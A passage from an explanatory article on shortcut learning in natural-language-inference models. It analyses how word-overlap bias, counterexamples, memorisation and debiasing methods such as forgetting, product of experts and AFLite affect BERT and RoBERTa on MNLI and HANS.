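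The paper reports no control that removes random examples, but the deletions of low-overlap pairs are a partial substitute. Deleting 1,801 entailment pairs lowered BERT's score by 0.5 points and RoBERTa's by 1.0, so BERT's drop without the 782 pairs can't be due to a smaller training set alone. The paper has no similar comparison for the 6,350 pairs, whose removal also shortens the second phase by nearly a tenth.

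The deletion also changes the label balance, as it did in Tu and colleagues' experiment. If two-thirds of the forgettables are non-entailment, deleting 6,350 of those non-entailment pairs raises entailment's share from about 33% to 37%. A better control would delete the same number of non-entailment pairs with little overlap.

The deletions left accuracy on the inference dataset WANLI within about half a point of the full method's for both models. But the full method had improved WANLI accuracy by only 2.1 points for BERT and 2.3 for RoBERTa, so there was little improvement to lose.

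### Overall accuracy hides part of the change

RoBERTa's overall HANS accuracy fell by only 0.5 points when the researchers left out the 6,350 pairs. Its accuracy fell by 8.9 points on non-entailment but rose by 7.8 on entailment, which nearly cancelled the loss. Judged by overall accuracy, RoBERTa kept 91% of the gain instead of 59%. After the smaller deletion, its overall accuracy rose slightly.

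Results on the two halves of HANS changed in opposite directions, as one would expect if the decision threshold had shifted. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues had already found that BERT could separate the HANS classes before the second phase, but only at a very high threshold. The figures for the two halves allow a rough check of whether the same is true here.

Signal detection theory has a standard measure, d′, of how well someone tells two classes apart, regardless of which answer they favour. For HANS it is

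d′ = z(accuracy on entailment) + z(accuracy on non-entailment),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For instance, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A model that guesses has a d′ of 0, however often it answers "entailment". The next table applies this formula to the published accuracies and also gives the share of HANS pairs that each model calls entailment. The correct share is 50%.

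| Second phase | BERT, answers "entailment" | BERT, d′ | RoBERTa, answers "entailment" | RoBERTa, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 1.6 | 75% | 2.1 |
| All forgettables | 68% | 1.5 | 59% | 1.7 |
| Without the 782 | 71% | 1.5 | 63% | 1.8 |
| Without the 6,350 | 71% | 1.5 | 68% | 2.0 |

By this measure, the second phase helped because it made both models answer "entailment" less often, and they had been giving that answer far too often. It did not make either model better at telling the classes apart. With an ideal threshold and no second phase, BERT would reach about 79% on HANS and RoBERTa about 86%, both higher than the forgetting method achieved.

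This is only an approximation, because the formula assumes that the model's scores for each class follow normal curves of equal width, and HANS mixes several kinds of pairs. Also, z changes quickly near 100%, so a small error in the 98.5% would noticeably change d′. If BERT's true accuracy on entailment were 97.3%, its d′ before the second phase would be 1.4 instead of 1.6. The figures therefore can't show that BERT got worse at separating the classes, but they give no sign that it improved.

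If this is right, the deleted counterexamples mainly helped to push the models away from answering "entailment". RoBERTa gave that answer for 59% of HANS pairs after the full second phase and for 68% when the 6,350 pairs were left out. The drop in accuracy on non-entailment pairs still shows a partial return to the overlap shortcut, but it does not mean that RoBERTa lost an understanding of word order that the full second phase had taught it.

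### What happens when the sentences share few words?

A general shift away from "entailment" should help when a model predicts that label too often, and hurt when the model already predicts it too rarely. Pairs with few shared words test the second case. Rajaee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, then measured their accuracy on all the pairs in SNLI, sorted by word overlap.

| Word overlap | BERT, entailment | BERT, non-entailment | RoBERTa, entailment | RoBERTa, non-entailment |
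|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 80% to below 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 60% to below 80% | 85.2% | 86.2% | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| 40% to below 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| 20% to below 40% | 64.5% | 95.1% | 78.5% | 93.8% |
| Above 0% to below 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

The researchers call the tendency to answer "non-entailment" at low overlap the reverse word-overlap bias. It covers more of the overlap range than the familiar bias, which appears only at full overlap, but it is milder. BERT gets more than half of the low-overlap entailment pairs right, compared with 13.3% of the full-overlap non-entailment pairs.

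BERT separates the two classes about equally well in all five bands below 80% overlap, with d′ between about 2.0 and 2.1. The main change as overlap falls is a shift in its bias away from answering "entailment". At full overlap, d′ drops to 1.6, so the model is biased towards one answer and also separates the classes less well.

Some low-overlap errors are not evidence of a shortcut. Rajaee and colleagues note that SNLI contains noisy examples, especially in minority groups, so some pairs labelled entailment may be mislabelled. A hypothesis worded differently from its premise can also require more background knowledge. One of their examples pairs young people playing poker at a table with "Youthful Human beings are gathered around a flat surface to play a card game." A model has to recognise several paraphrases to label this pair correctly.

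*Augmenting NLP data to counter Annotation Artifacts for NLI Tasks* (2023) found a similar pattern when comparing the 1,000 highest-overlap entailment pairs in a validation set with the 1,000 lowest-overlap pairs. The model got 95.1% of the high-overlap pairs right and misclassified 9% more of the low-overlap ones.

The bias can matter when people use inference models to check whether a summary is faithful to its source. In *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024), many pairs of source and summary sentences that shared few two-word phrases received low entailment scores. Such a checker could wrongly reject a faithful summary because it rewords the source.

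New datasets can still encourage the bias. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, filtered its examples to make overlap more similar across labels. Entailment pairs still had the highest average overlap, at 0.41, compared with 0.34 for contradiction and 0.30 for neutral. Guessing the label from overlap alone was right for 54.1% of the normal set but only 39.7% of a harder version.

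### Three debiasing methods fail at low overlap

Rajaee and colleagues tested three debiasing methods across the same bands: the forgetting method with all its forgettable examples, fine-tuning for 20 epochs instead of three, and a product of experts with TinyBERT as the biased model.

These methods raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS from 29.3% to 55.9%, 32.6% and 62.2% respectively. All three also improved accuracy on SNLI's full-overlap non-entailment pairs. But accuracy on entailment pairs with little overlap stayed low, at about the same level as with ordinary training or worse. The product of experts also cut BERT's accuracy on the entailment half of HANS from 98.5% to 71.6%.

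The forgetting method failed here even though its second phase contained 1,801 low-overlap entailment pairs, more than twice the number of full-overlap counterexamples. Including counterexamples in the second phase is therefore not enough to correct a shortcut. If the method makes the model predict "entailment" less often overall, that would explain why it helps at full overlap but not at low overlap. Alternatively, the 1,801 pairs may have been too few to outweigh the other forgettable examples, or too many of them may have had wrong labels.

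The deletion experiment does not test how much these 1,801 pairs help correct the reverse bias. Rajaee and colleagues measured the effects of deletion on MNLI, HANS and WANLI, but HANS contains only full-overlap pairs. They would also have needed to measure accuracy on low-overlap entailment pairs.

A separate experiment shows that fine-tuning on very few examples can sharply shift the balance between answers. The researchers turned each inference pair into a sentence with a missing word, which BERT could fill with "yes", "maybe" or "no". Before fine-tuning, BERT got 57.5% of HANS entailment pairs and 53.1% of non-entailment pairs right, so it had little bias towards either answer. After fine-tuning on 64 random examples per label, it got 99.4% of entailment pairs and 1.1% of non-entailment pairs right.

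When the 64 examples per label were spread evenly over four levels of overlap, BERT scored 69.8% on entailment and 35.1% on non-entailment. Balancing made it less biased, but its overall accuracy was still only 52.4%. It changed how often it gave each answer without learning to tell the classes apart. Results varied greatly between runs, and balancing helped less at some other training-set sizes.

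### The first phase had already shown the deleted pairs

Rajaee and colleagues describe removing examples only from the forgettable set, so BERT and RoBERTa had already trained on all 782 HANS-like pairs for three epochs. The pattern was missing only from the second phase, yet the researchers suggest that their results raise the question of how models extrapolate to patterns unseen during training.

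A network can retain what it learned from a few examples through a long period of training without them. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one target class. They used datasets of handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs (CIFAR-10). To measure how strongly a network had learned the false association, they added the pattern to test images. Their spurious score is the share of these images for which the predicted probability of the target class rose by more than 0.1.

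With the strongest pattern, random noise over the whole image, the spurious score rose markedly with only one to three altered images among at least 50,000. In runs with between 3 and 100 altered images, Yang and colleagues then removed those images and trained for another 70 epochs, as long as the original training. The spurious scores stayed about the same on all three datasets.

The paper also analyses a simple linear model, which helps to explain why a learned pattern can persist. Let *b* be the weight that the model puts on the pattern. Once no training example contains the pattern, the gradient on this weight is

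(v + d) *b*,

where *v* measures how much the pattern's features still vary at random in the remaining examples, and *d* is the strength of weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. If both are zero, the gradient is zero and the weight never changes. Otherwise, each update multiplies the weight by 1 − η(v + d), where η is the learning rate. If η were 0.001 and v + d were 0.01, it would take about 69,000 updates to halve the weight. By comparison, three epochs on 66,000 pairs in batches of 32 take about 6,200 updates.

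BERT could similarly keep what it learned from the counterexamples in the first phase, but Yang and colleagues studied only image classifiers, and their planted images taught a false association instead of contradicting one. The planted pattern was also completely absent from the later training data, while word overlap varies throughout the forgetting method's second phase, so that phase can strengthen or weaken what BERT has learned about overlap.

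Such learning does not always last. In Zhang and Pavlick's experiment, further training on synthetic data brought back the overlap shortcut. The forgetting method's second phase is much less likely to bring it back, because relatively few of its examples are pairs that fit the shortcut.

Research on retraining only part of a network also supports the idea that a model can learn more in the first phase than its answers show. A network's last layer combines the features from earlier layers into a prediction. One hypothesis is that ordinary training teaches the earlier layers useful features but makes the last layer rely too much on spurious ones. According to *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023), retraining only the last layer on examples from the original training distribution can be enough to improve robustness.

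LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, varied how many of the retraining examples came from the group on which the model did worst, while keeping the total constant. Retraining could still help substantially when only a small proportion came from that group. In a dataset of online comments, retraining on held-out data balanced by class but not by group raised worst-group accuracy to 80.4%, compared with 61.4% for ordinary training with balanced classes.

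Last-layer retraining did not work on MNLI. With groups based on label and negation, worst-group accuracy was 69.2% with ordinary training and 64.7% with last-layer retraining. A version that retrained on examples where the final model disagreed with an earlier version of itself reached 70.7%, but this varied by 2.5 points between runs. The evidence that a model can recover from a shortcut without many new counterexamples is therefore weaker for MNLI, the dataset that matters most here. The forgetting method also updates the whole network rather than only the last layer, so it could succeed or fail for different reasons.

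### What do the remaining hard examples contribute?

When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues ran the second phase on random pairs, HANS accuracy barely improved. Seeing minority examples in the first phase therefore can't by itself explain the gain that remains when they are left out of the second. Something about the forgettable examples must help the model use what it has already learned, even without the most obvious counterexamples.

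Part of the answer may be that overlap remains a poor guide to the label after the deletions. In the original forgettable set, average overlap by the stricter Jaccard index was 0.30 for non-entailment pairs and 0.26 for entailment pairs. Suppose that 44,000 of the 66,000 forgettables are non-entailment, and that the 6,350 deleted pairs have an average index of 0.5. The average for the remaining non-entailment pairs would then be

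(44,000 × 0.30 − 6,350 × 0.5) / 37,650 ≈ 0.27.

This is almost the same as the average for entailment. The second phase would no longer favour the reverse of the shortcut, but it would not favour the shortcut either. In the full training set, entailment pairs have clearly more overlap.

However, averages may not reflect what happens at full overlap. Without the 782 counterexamples, every full-overlap pair in the second phase is entailment, so BERT could relearn the shortcut from these pairs. It still gained 21.0 points on HANS non-entailment, so the other forgettable examples evidently outweighed any such effect.

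The remaining examples could do so in at least two ways. Non-entailment pairs with moderate overlap might teach the model to pay attention to the words that differ. Or pairs that BERT wrongly labels entailment, for whatever reason, might make it more cautious about giving that label. Greater caution fits the d′ figures better, because the models got no better at separating the HANS classes. But accuracy on WANLI also rose slightly, so the remaining examples may also have taught the models something more general.

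The most plausible account combines these explanations. In the first phase, the model learns enough, partly from counterexamples, to separate many of the HANS pairs, but it still predicts "entailment" too often. Training on the hard examples then raises its threshold for predicting "entailment". Full-overlap counterexamples contribute more to this shift than most other pairs, but many other hard examples also contribute.

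### Do these results contradict the whole-set deletions?

Tu and colleagues deleted high-overlap counterexamples from all of MNLI, which left most pre-trained models close to chance on HANS. Rajaee and colleagues deleted pairs only from the second phase, and BERT still scored about 72%. These results are compatible, because a model may need counterexamples at some point in training without needing them again at the end. Tu and colleagues also deleted more data, at least 17,000 pairs in their largest deletion compared with at most 6,350 for Rajaee and colleagues.

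Leaving out 782 pairs reduced BERT's gain on non-entailment by about a fifth, so Rajaee and colleagues' own results count against the stronger conclusion that minority examples don't matter for debiasing. Without that conclusion, the two studies don't conflict. In both, removing counterexamples did disproportionate harm, although the harm was much smaller when the model had already trained on them.

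Deleting the same pairs from both phases would be a more direct test. If the second phase then improved accuracy on HANS non-entailment little or not at all, the surviving gain must depend on what the model learned from the counterexamples in the first phase. If it still brought a gain of around 20 points, other hard examples would be enough to produce it. Measuring accuracy at many thresholds would also show whether the model separated the classes better or had only become less likely to answer "entailment".

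## Why can a few hundred counterexamples affect a model trained on hundreds of thousands?

A model learns mostly from the examples it still gets wrong. Once it has picked up a shortcut, examples that fit the shortcut produce little loss and barely change the weights. Each counterexample produces a large loss, so a small group of them can have a large effect. The model can reduce that loss by learning a better rule or by memorising the counterexamples, but memorising them may not help with new cases.

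### A toy case

Suppose a training set has 100 examples and two possible labels. A core feature always gives the right label, and a spurious feature gives it for 95 of the examples. In the test set, the spurious feature is right only half the time.

| What the model learns | Errors on all 100 training examples | Errors after deleting the 5 counterexamples | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spurious rule | 5 | 0 | 50% |
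| The core rule | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| The spurious rule plus 5 memorised exceptions | 0 | 0 | about 50% |

With all 100 examples, the core rule fits better than the spurious rule. Without the five counterexamples, both rules fit perfectly, so the model will probably learn whichever feature is easier to pick up.

The five counterexamples also account for most of the loss. A model that uses only the spurious feature gets the lowest loss by giving its answer a probability of 95%. Its total loss is then 95 × 0.05 + 5 × 3.00 ≈ 20, and three-quarters of that comes from the counterexamples.

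The same thing can happen in MNLI, where 2,158 full-overlap pairs support the shortcut and 261 contradict it. Suppose a model gives entailment a probability of 99% for all of them. Each pair pushes the model's score in proportion to one minus the probability of the correct label. The supporting pairs push with a total strength of 2,158 × 0.01 ≈ 22, and the counterexamples push the other way with 261 × 0.99 ≈ 258. The remaining 390,000 pairs matter less here because they lack full overlap.

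This push alone would not make the model abandon the shortcut. The two sides balance when the probability of entailment has fallen to 89%, and the model still answers "entailment" every time. To get the counterexamples right, it has to use other information, which could be word order or details that identify individual pairs. Either could give the same training accuracy, so the model can fit the counterexamples perfectly without doing better on new data.

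### When is it easier to memorise?

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) simulated a similar case in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*. The spurious feature agreed with the label in 90% of training examples, and they made it five times as strong as the core feature so the model would learn it first. They compared two versions of the data.

In one version, the inputs contained only these two features. The model learned the spurious feature first, then had to use the core feature to fit the minority examples. It classified new minority examples correctly. In the other version, each input also contained random numbers unique to that example, like the incidental details of a photograph. The model used these numbers to memorise the minority examples. It reached zero training loss but failed on new minority examples.

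The researchers also prove a similar result for a linear model. With enough random numbers per example and a strong enough spurious feature, the model fits all the training data but follows the spurious feature on nearly every new example. The theorem only requires the spurious feature to be right in more than 50.1% of training examples, so even a very large minority may not help if memorising is easy enough.

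A rough calculation shows why the number of counterexamples can matter more than their share of the dataset. Suppose a linear model follows the spurious feature, and correcting a counterexample means shifting its score by *c*. If the core feature has size 1, a weight of *c* on it corrects every counterexample at once and adds *c*² to the sum of squared weights, which training tends to keep small. Correcting one counterexample through its own random numbers adds *c*²/*R*, where *R* is the sum of their squares. If those numbers are unrelated across examples, memorising *k* counterexamples adds about

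*k* *c*²/*R*.

Memorising therefore takes less than using the core feature when *k* is below *R*. If *R* is 100, memorising five exceptions takes a twentieth as much as using the core feature, but memorising 200 takes twice as much. The calculation keeps the weight on the spurious feature fixed, and real networks are not linear, so it cannot be used to predict how many counterexamples BERT needs.

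Memorisation can also be harmless. In another simulation, Bayat and colleagues trained models to fit a curve to slightly inaccurate data. A model given small random numbers learned the true curve and used the numbers only to fit the errors. A model given numbers ten times as large learned the curve only partly, and a model given none had to distort the curve to fit the errors. A model that can memorise a few mislabelled examples may therefore learn a better rule than one that cannot.

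### Signs of memorisation in trained networks

If a network memorises minority examples, it should do better on the ones it was trained on than on new ones. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found this gap in the bird photographs with spurious backgrounds.

| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
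| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |

The gap is about 12 points for both minority groups and at most 1.4 for the majority groups. The researchers then switched off up to three of the network's channels with the largest weights or gradients. Training accuracy changed by up to 12.0 points for minority groups but at most 2.2 for majority groups. Test accuracy stayed relatively stable, which suggests that these channels stored information about particular training images.

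However, this network misclassified more than half of the landbirds on water even during training. Memorisation cannot explain those errors, because the network had not fitted those images. Its behaviour lies between following the spurious rule without exception and following it with every exception memorised.

In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) looked for memorisation in CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. The task was to recognise blond hair, and only about 1% of the training photographs showed blond men. For each of 100 minority photographs and 100 others, they removed channels from the network one at a time until its answer changed, choosing channels that had little effect on other photographs. Minority photographs generally required fewer removals. Removing the channels tied to a minority photograph improved test accuracy on the worst group in about three-quarters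 of cases.

FairDropout uses this finding during training. It splits the units in one layer into a shared set, which every example uses, and a reserved set, from which each example gets its own fixed random selection. This is meant to make memorised details collect in the reserved units, which the method switches off at test time. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was about 45% with the reserved units on and about 80% with them off.

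Bayat and colleagues developed a different method, memorisation-aware training. They train two networks on separate halves of the data, so each example gets a prediction from a network that has not seen it. They then train the main model with the logarithm of this held-out prediction added to its scores, much as in a product of experts. Because the prediction is held out, a memorised counterexample still shows up as an error. The next table compares worst-group accuracy for both methods when the researchers had no group labels for training or tuning.

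| Dataset | Ordinary training → FairDropout | Ordinary training → memorisation-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | 57.6% → 77.8% | 66.4% → 88.1% |
| CelebA | 69.1% → 75.6% | 54.3% → 89.9% |
| MNLI, grouped by label and negation | 66.4% → 70.3% | 67.9% → 73.0% |

The methods are hard to compare because their baselines differ. FairDropout's gain on CelebA is only 6.5 points here because tuned ordinary training scores much higher than 45%.

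The gains do not prove that memorisation caused the original failures, because memorisation-aware training also gives more weight to examples that the shortcut gets wrong, which can help for other reasons. FairDropout is a more direct test. On CelebA, an image dataset, the same trained network improves when the reserved units are off. On MNLI, FairDropout's gain of 3.9 points is not much larger than the spread between runs, which was over two points for both methods. The evidence that networks memorise minority examples is therefore stronger for images than for BERT.

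### The long-tail account

An earlier line of research treated memorisation as useful. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the idea that natural data contain many rare kinds of example, some appearing only once in the training set. A network cannot distinguish useful rare examples from mistakes, so it has to memorise both to do well on the rare cases.

They define memorisation as the difference that including an example in the training set makes to the model's chance of classifying it correctly:

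mem(*i*) = P(correct on *i* | trained with *i*) − P(correct on *i* | trained without *i*).

To estimate memorisation, they trained thousands of networks on random subsets containing 70% of the data. In ImageNet, a large photograph collection, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6.

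Feldman and Zhang also searched CIFAR-100 for pairs in which a memorised training image strongly affected accuracy on a particular test image. They found 1,015 pairs, involving 888 test images. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test images, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the loss. Most of these test images depended strongly on only one training image.

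All these results concern in-distribution accuracy. Memorising rare cases could matter much more if they are more common in a new test set. Suppose memorisation improves accuracy on one rare kind of example by 20 points. This adds 0.2 points to overall accuracy if such examples make up 1% of the test set, but 10 points if they make up half.

But the benefit may not extend to examples that share only an abstract pattern. In most of the pairs, the training and test images looked very similar, and the strongest effects almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs from the same shoot. A memorised MNLI counterexample might help with a close variant but not with a HANS pair that uses different words and shares only the kind of reversal.

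### Does BERT memorise its counterexamples?

Tu and colleagues' training curves suggest that BERT generalises from the counterexamples rather than only memorising them. As BERT slowly fitted the high-overlap counterexamples, its accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind improved too. Memorisation alone would have reduced the training loss without improving held-out accuracy. HANS accuracy also kept rising until about the tenth epoch, well after MNLI accuracy had levelled off.

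After the tenth epoch, the loss on the minority pairs kept falling, but held-out accuracy did not improve. BERT may have been memorising pairs it could not classify any other way, or only raising the probability of the correct label on pairs it already classified correctly. Tu and colleagues leave open the question of why pre-trained models do not overfit to the minority examples.

Learning may be slow partly because the counterexamples appear so rarely. MNLI contains 261 full-overlap counterexamples, so with 32 pairs per batch, only about one batch in 47 includes one. Over three epochs, the model trains on each one three times, with thousands of updates on other examples in between. Researchers who stop training when MNLI accuracy levels off may therefore stop too early.

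It is unclear how much training for more epochs helps. Tu and colleagues trained for up to 20 epochs and reached 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% in earlier work by McCoy and colleagues. But Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues reached 62.9% after only three epochs, so training length may not explain Tu and colleagues' improvement. Rajaee and colleagues found that training for 20 epochs instead of three raised accuracy on non-entailment pairs by only 3.3 points.

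### How many counterexamples does a pattern need?

The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on how difficult the pattern is. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on the challenge sets, the models needed far more examples to learn PAWS than HANS. HANS pairs come from a few templates, while PAWS includes varied sentences such as "What's classy if you're poor, but trashy if you're rich?" PAWS sentences also have more complex grammar, with parse trees averaging 11.4 levels compared with 7.5, and BERT's accuracy fell as the trees got taller. The experiment does not measure how many counterexamples MNLI or QQP would need, because models trained on those datasets also have to overcome a shortcut that the rest of the data support.

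Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, varied the difficulty and number of counterexamples. They trained a small network from scratch to label sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was whether the sequence contained a 2. The core feature varied from easy (the sequence contains a 1) to hard (two neighbouring numbers are the same). They started with 200,000 examples in which the two features always agreed, then added between 10 and 100,000 counterexamples of each kind.

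With the easy core feature, the network learned the right rule even when examples with both features outnumbered those with only the 2 by 10,000 to 1. With the hard feature, it often failed to learn the rule even when the two kinds of example were equally common. It stopped relying on the 2 but did not reliably use the repeated numbers instead.

Small numbers of counterexamples sometimes made the network switch to a different shortcut. Jha and colleagues added positive examples that had the core feature but no 2. When these made up no more than about 1% of the training data, they mainly taught the network to answer "positive" more often when there was no 2. Accuracy improved on examples like the added ones but stayed the same or fell on negative ones. This resembles the shifted threshold in the forgetting method. A test set containing only examples like the added ones would have made the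 change look like real progress.

Adding counterexamples of one kind also did little to improve accuracy on the other kind. Adding negative examples with a 2 had no clear effect on accuracy for positive examples without one. Similarly, debiasing methods that helped BERT with high-overlap non-entailment did not help it with low-overlap entailment.

### What the toy case leaves out

The toy case leaves out **pre-training**, which can make a core feature easier to use. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa on sentences whose labels fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. They then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with sentences whose labels fitted only the grammatical rule.

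In one task, the grammatical rule was whether a sentence had an irregular past-tense verb, and the superficial rule was whether it was in title case. RoBERTa-base, pre-trained on about 30 billion words, needed only 10 counterexamples among 10,000 sentences to learn the grammatical rule. Versions pre-trained on 100 million or a billion words needed 100, and the version pre-trained on a million words never learned it. In separate tests, even models with little pre-training could learn most of the grammatical features when no superficial rule also fit the labels. More pre-training mainly made the models more likely to use those features instead of superficial ones.

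RoBERTa-base sometimes used the grammatical rule without seeing any counterexamples. A model can therefore use a core rule even when the fine-tuning data don't favour it, although most pre-trained models fell to about chance on HANS after Tu and colleagues' deletions. The difference may arise because judging entailment is harder than recognising a verb form. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a model's use of a feature depends both on how easily it can extract the feature after pre-training and on how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide.

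Real features can also be graded. Word overlap ranges from 0 to 1, so a non-entailment pair with 90% overlap is still evidence against the shortcut, but weaker evidence than a pair with full overlap. A model can fit pairs with partial overlap by applying the shortcut only at full overlap, without learning anything about word order.

**Several shortcuts** can operate at once. Suppose that three of the five toy counterexamples fit a second spurious feature. A model that combines both shortcuts makes only two errors, so there is less error left for the core rule to correct. This could easily happen in MNLI, where 133 of the 261 full-overlap counterexamples contain a negation only in the premise. When Bayat and colleagues added a second spurious feature to their simulation, ordinary training with memorisable noise did no better than chance on the smallest group.

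Finally, the toy case assumes that every label is correct. If 5.6% of the labels on MNLI's 2,419 full-overlap pairs are wrong, even a perfect core rule would disagree with about 135 of them. The overlap rule disagrees with 261, so the core rule's advantage would be about 126 pairs, roughly half the number of counterexamples.

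## Is it safe to discard the examples that look biased?

When researchers deleted every example that a biased model got right, accuracy on ordinary test data fell sharply and some models learned the reverse of the shortcut, even though examples that fit a shortcut produce little loss once a model has learned it. More selective filtering worked much better, at least for pre-trained language models. Some methods that keep all the data also improved robustness, with little or no drop in ordinary accuracy.

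### Deletion, reweighting and product of experts

Deletion removes every example that the biased model gets right. The softer methods only reduce the influence of these examples: reweighting multiplies the loss by one minus the biased model's probability for the correct label, and a product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities. In the version from He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, the combined probability of label *y* is

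p(y) ∝ p_b(y) · p_m(y),

where p_b comes from the biased model and p_m from the main model. Dividing by the sum over all labels makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Training on an example raises the main model's score for the correct label, with a strength of one minus the combined probability of that label. The table compares this strength across methods for a three-label task, assuming the main model still gives all three labels equal probability and the biased model splits its remaining probability equally between the two wrong labels.

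| Biased model's probability for the correct label | Ordinary training | Deletion | Reweighting | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.67 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 2% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.98 |

Under all three methods, an example that the biased model gets right with 98% confidence has almost no effect on training. The methods differ most when the model's confidence is near the middle of the range. At 40% confidence, the biased model is right but hardly better than a guess, and deletion still removes the example completely.

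In a product of experts, the push also depends on the main model's prediction. If both models give the correct label 80% and each wrong label 10%, the combined probability of the correct label is 0.64 / 0.66 ≈ 97%. The push is then 0.03, compared with 0.20 in ordinary training, so the main model nearly stops learning from the example while still fairly uncertain about its label.

Deletion works well if the biased model has learned only the shortcut. He et al. tested this by adding a word such as "entailment" to the start of SNLI hypotheses. The word usually gave away the correct label in training but was random in the test set. When it gave away the label in 90% of training examples, ordinary training lost about 20 points of accuracy. Deleting exactly the examples in which the word gave away the label worked better than ordinary training, and accuracy fell when the share of such examples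 was high only because fewer examples remained. If the word gave away every label, no method could do better than guessing.

### Deleting everything the biased model gets right

Realistic biased models also learn part of the task, so deleting the examples they get right removes useful training data. He et al. tested this deletion as a baseline called RM, for "remove". They used three biased models: a BERT model that sees only the hypothesis, a bag-of-words model, and a model with hand-made features such as word overlap and negation.

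The table shows results for BERT trained on MNLI. The HANS columns give F1 scores on the pairs that rearrange words. F1 combines the share of a class's members that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 66.7 on entailment and 0 on non-entailment.

| Training method | MNLI accuracy | HANS entailment, F1 | HANS non-entailment, F1 |
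|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 67.2 | 7.8 |
| Product of experts, hypothesis only | 84.3% | 84.7 | 79.8 |
| Product of experts, bag-of-words | 82.1% | 80.8 | 75.2 |
| Product of experts, hand-made features | 81.7% | 77.4 | 70.9 |
| Deletion, hypothesis only | 65.5% | 67.2 | 46.0 |
| Deletion, bag-of-words | 54.9% | 5.4 | 66.4 |
| Deletion, hand-made features | 51.7% | 10.0 | 66.0 |

With the last two biased models, deleting examples made BERT answer "non-entailment" for nearly every HANS pair. This is probably because the biased model's answer is wrong for every remaining example. If that model answers "entailment" whenever overlap is high, the remaining high-overlap pairs are all non-entailment, and BERT can learn the reverse shortcut. The same effect could explain why a smaller network scored only 22.2% on SNLI when the bag-of-words model was used to delete examples, well below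 the 33% expected from guessing.

He and colleagues report no random-removal control, but the smaller training set can't explain most of the damage. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained BERT on only 63,390 random MNLI pairs, and it reached 79.9%. He and colleagues' bag-of-words model got 66.1% of the development pairs right, which suggests that deleting the training pairs it got right left about a third of MNLI, or roughly 130,000 pairs. It may have left fewer, since such models can memorise training examples.

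Deleting examples with the hypothesis-only model did not reverse the overlap shortcut, presumably because that model reads only the hypothesis and cannot detect overlap with the premise. BERT's F1 on entailment stayed at 67.2, while its F1 on non-entailment rose from 7.8 to 46.0. On the HANS pairs whose hypothesis is a clause of the premise, deletion gave a better non-entailment score than any product of experts (72.2 vs. at most 61.0). But it lowered the MNLI score by 19 points.

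### Filtering in rounds

AFLite is a deletion method that checks for shortcuts again after each round of removals. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI. They first trained RoBERTa-large on a random tenth of the data and used it to turn every remaining pair into a list of numbers. Then they repeated three steps:

1. Split the data at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one part and use it to predict the labels of the other.
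2. For each example, calculate the fraction of these held-out predictions that were correct.
3. Delete a batch of the most predictable examples, provided that their scores exceed a threshold.

The process stops when too few examples exceed the threshold or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

AFLite trains new classifiers in each round, which should make it less likely than RM to create a reverse shortcut. If one round deletes so many high-overlap entailment pairs that overlap begins to predict non-entailment, the next classifiers can learn this, and AFLite will start deleting high-overlap non-entailment pairs. Filtering once with one model was less thorough. RoBERTa-large reached 72.1% on the resulting dataset, compared with 62.6% on an AFLite dataset of the same size.

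AFLite reduced SNLI from 550,000 to 182,000 pairs. The table shows how accurately RoBERTa-large classified non-entailment pairs in HANS, averaged over five runs.

| Training pairs | Rearranged words | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 550,000 | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random 182,000 | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Filtered 182,000 | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

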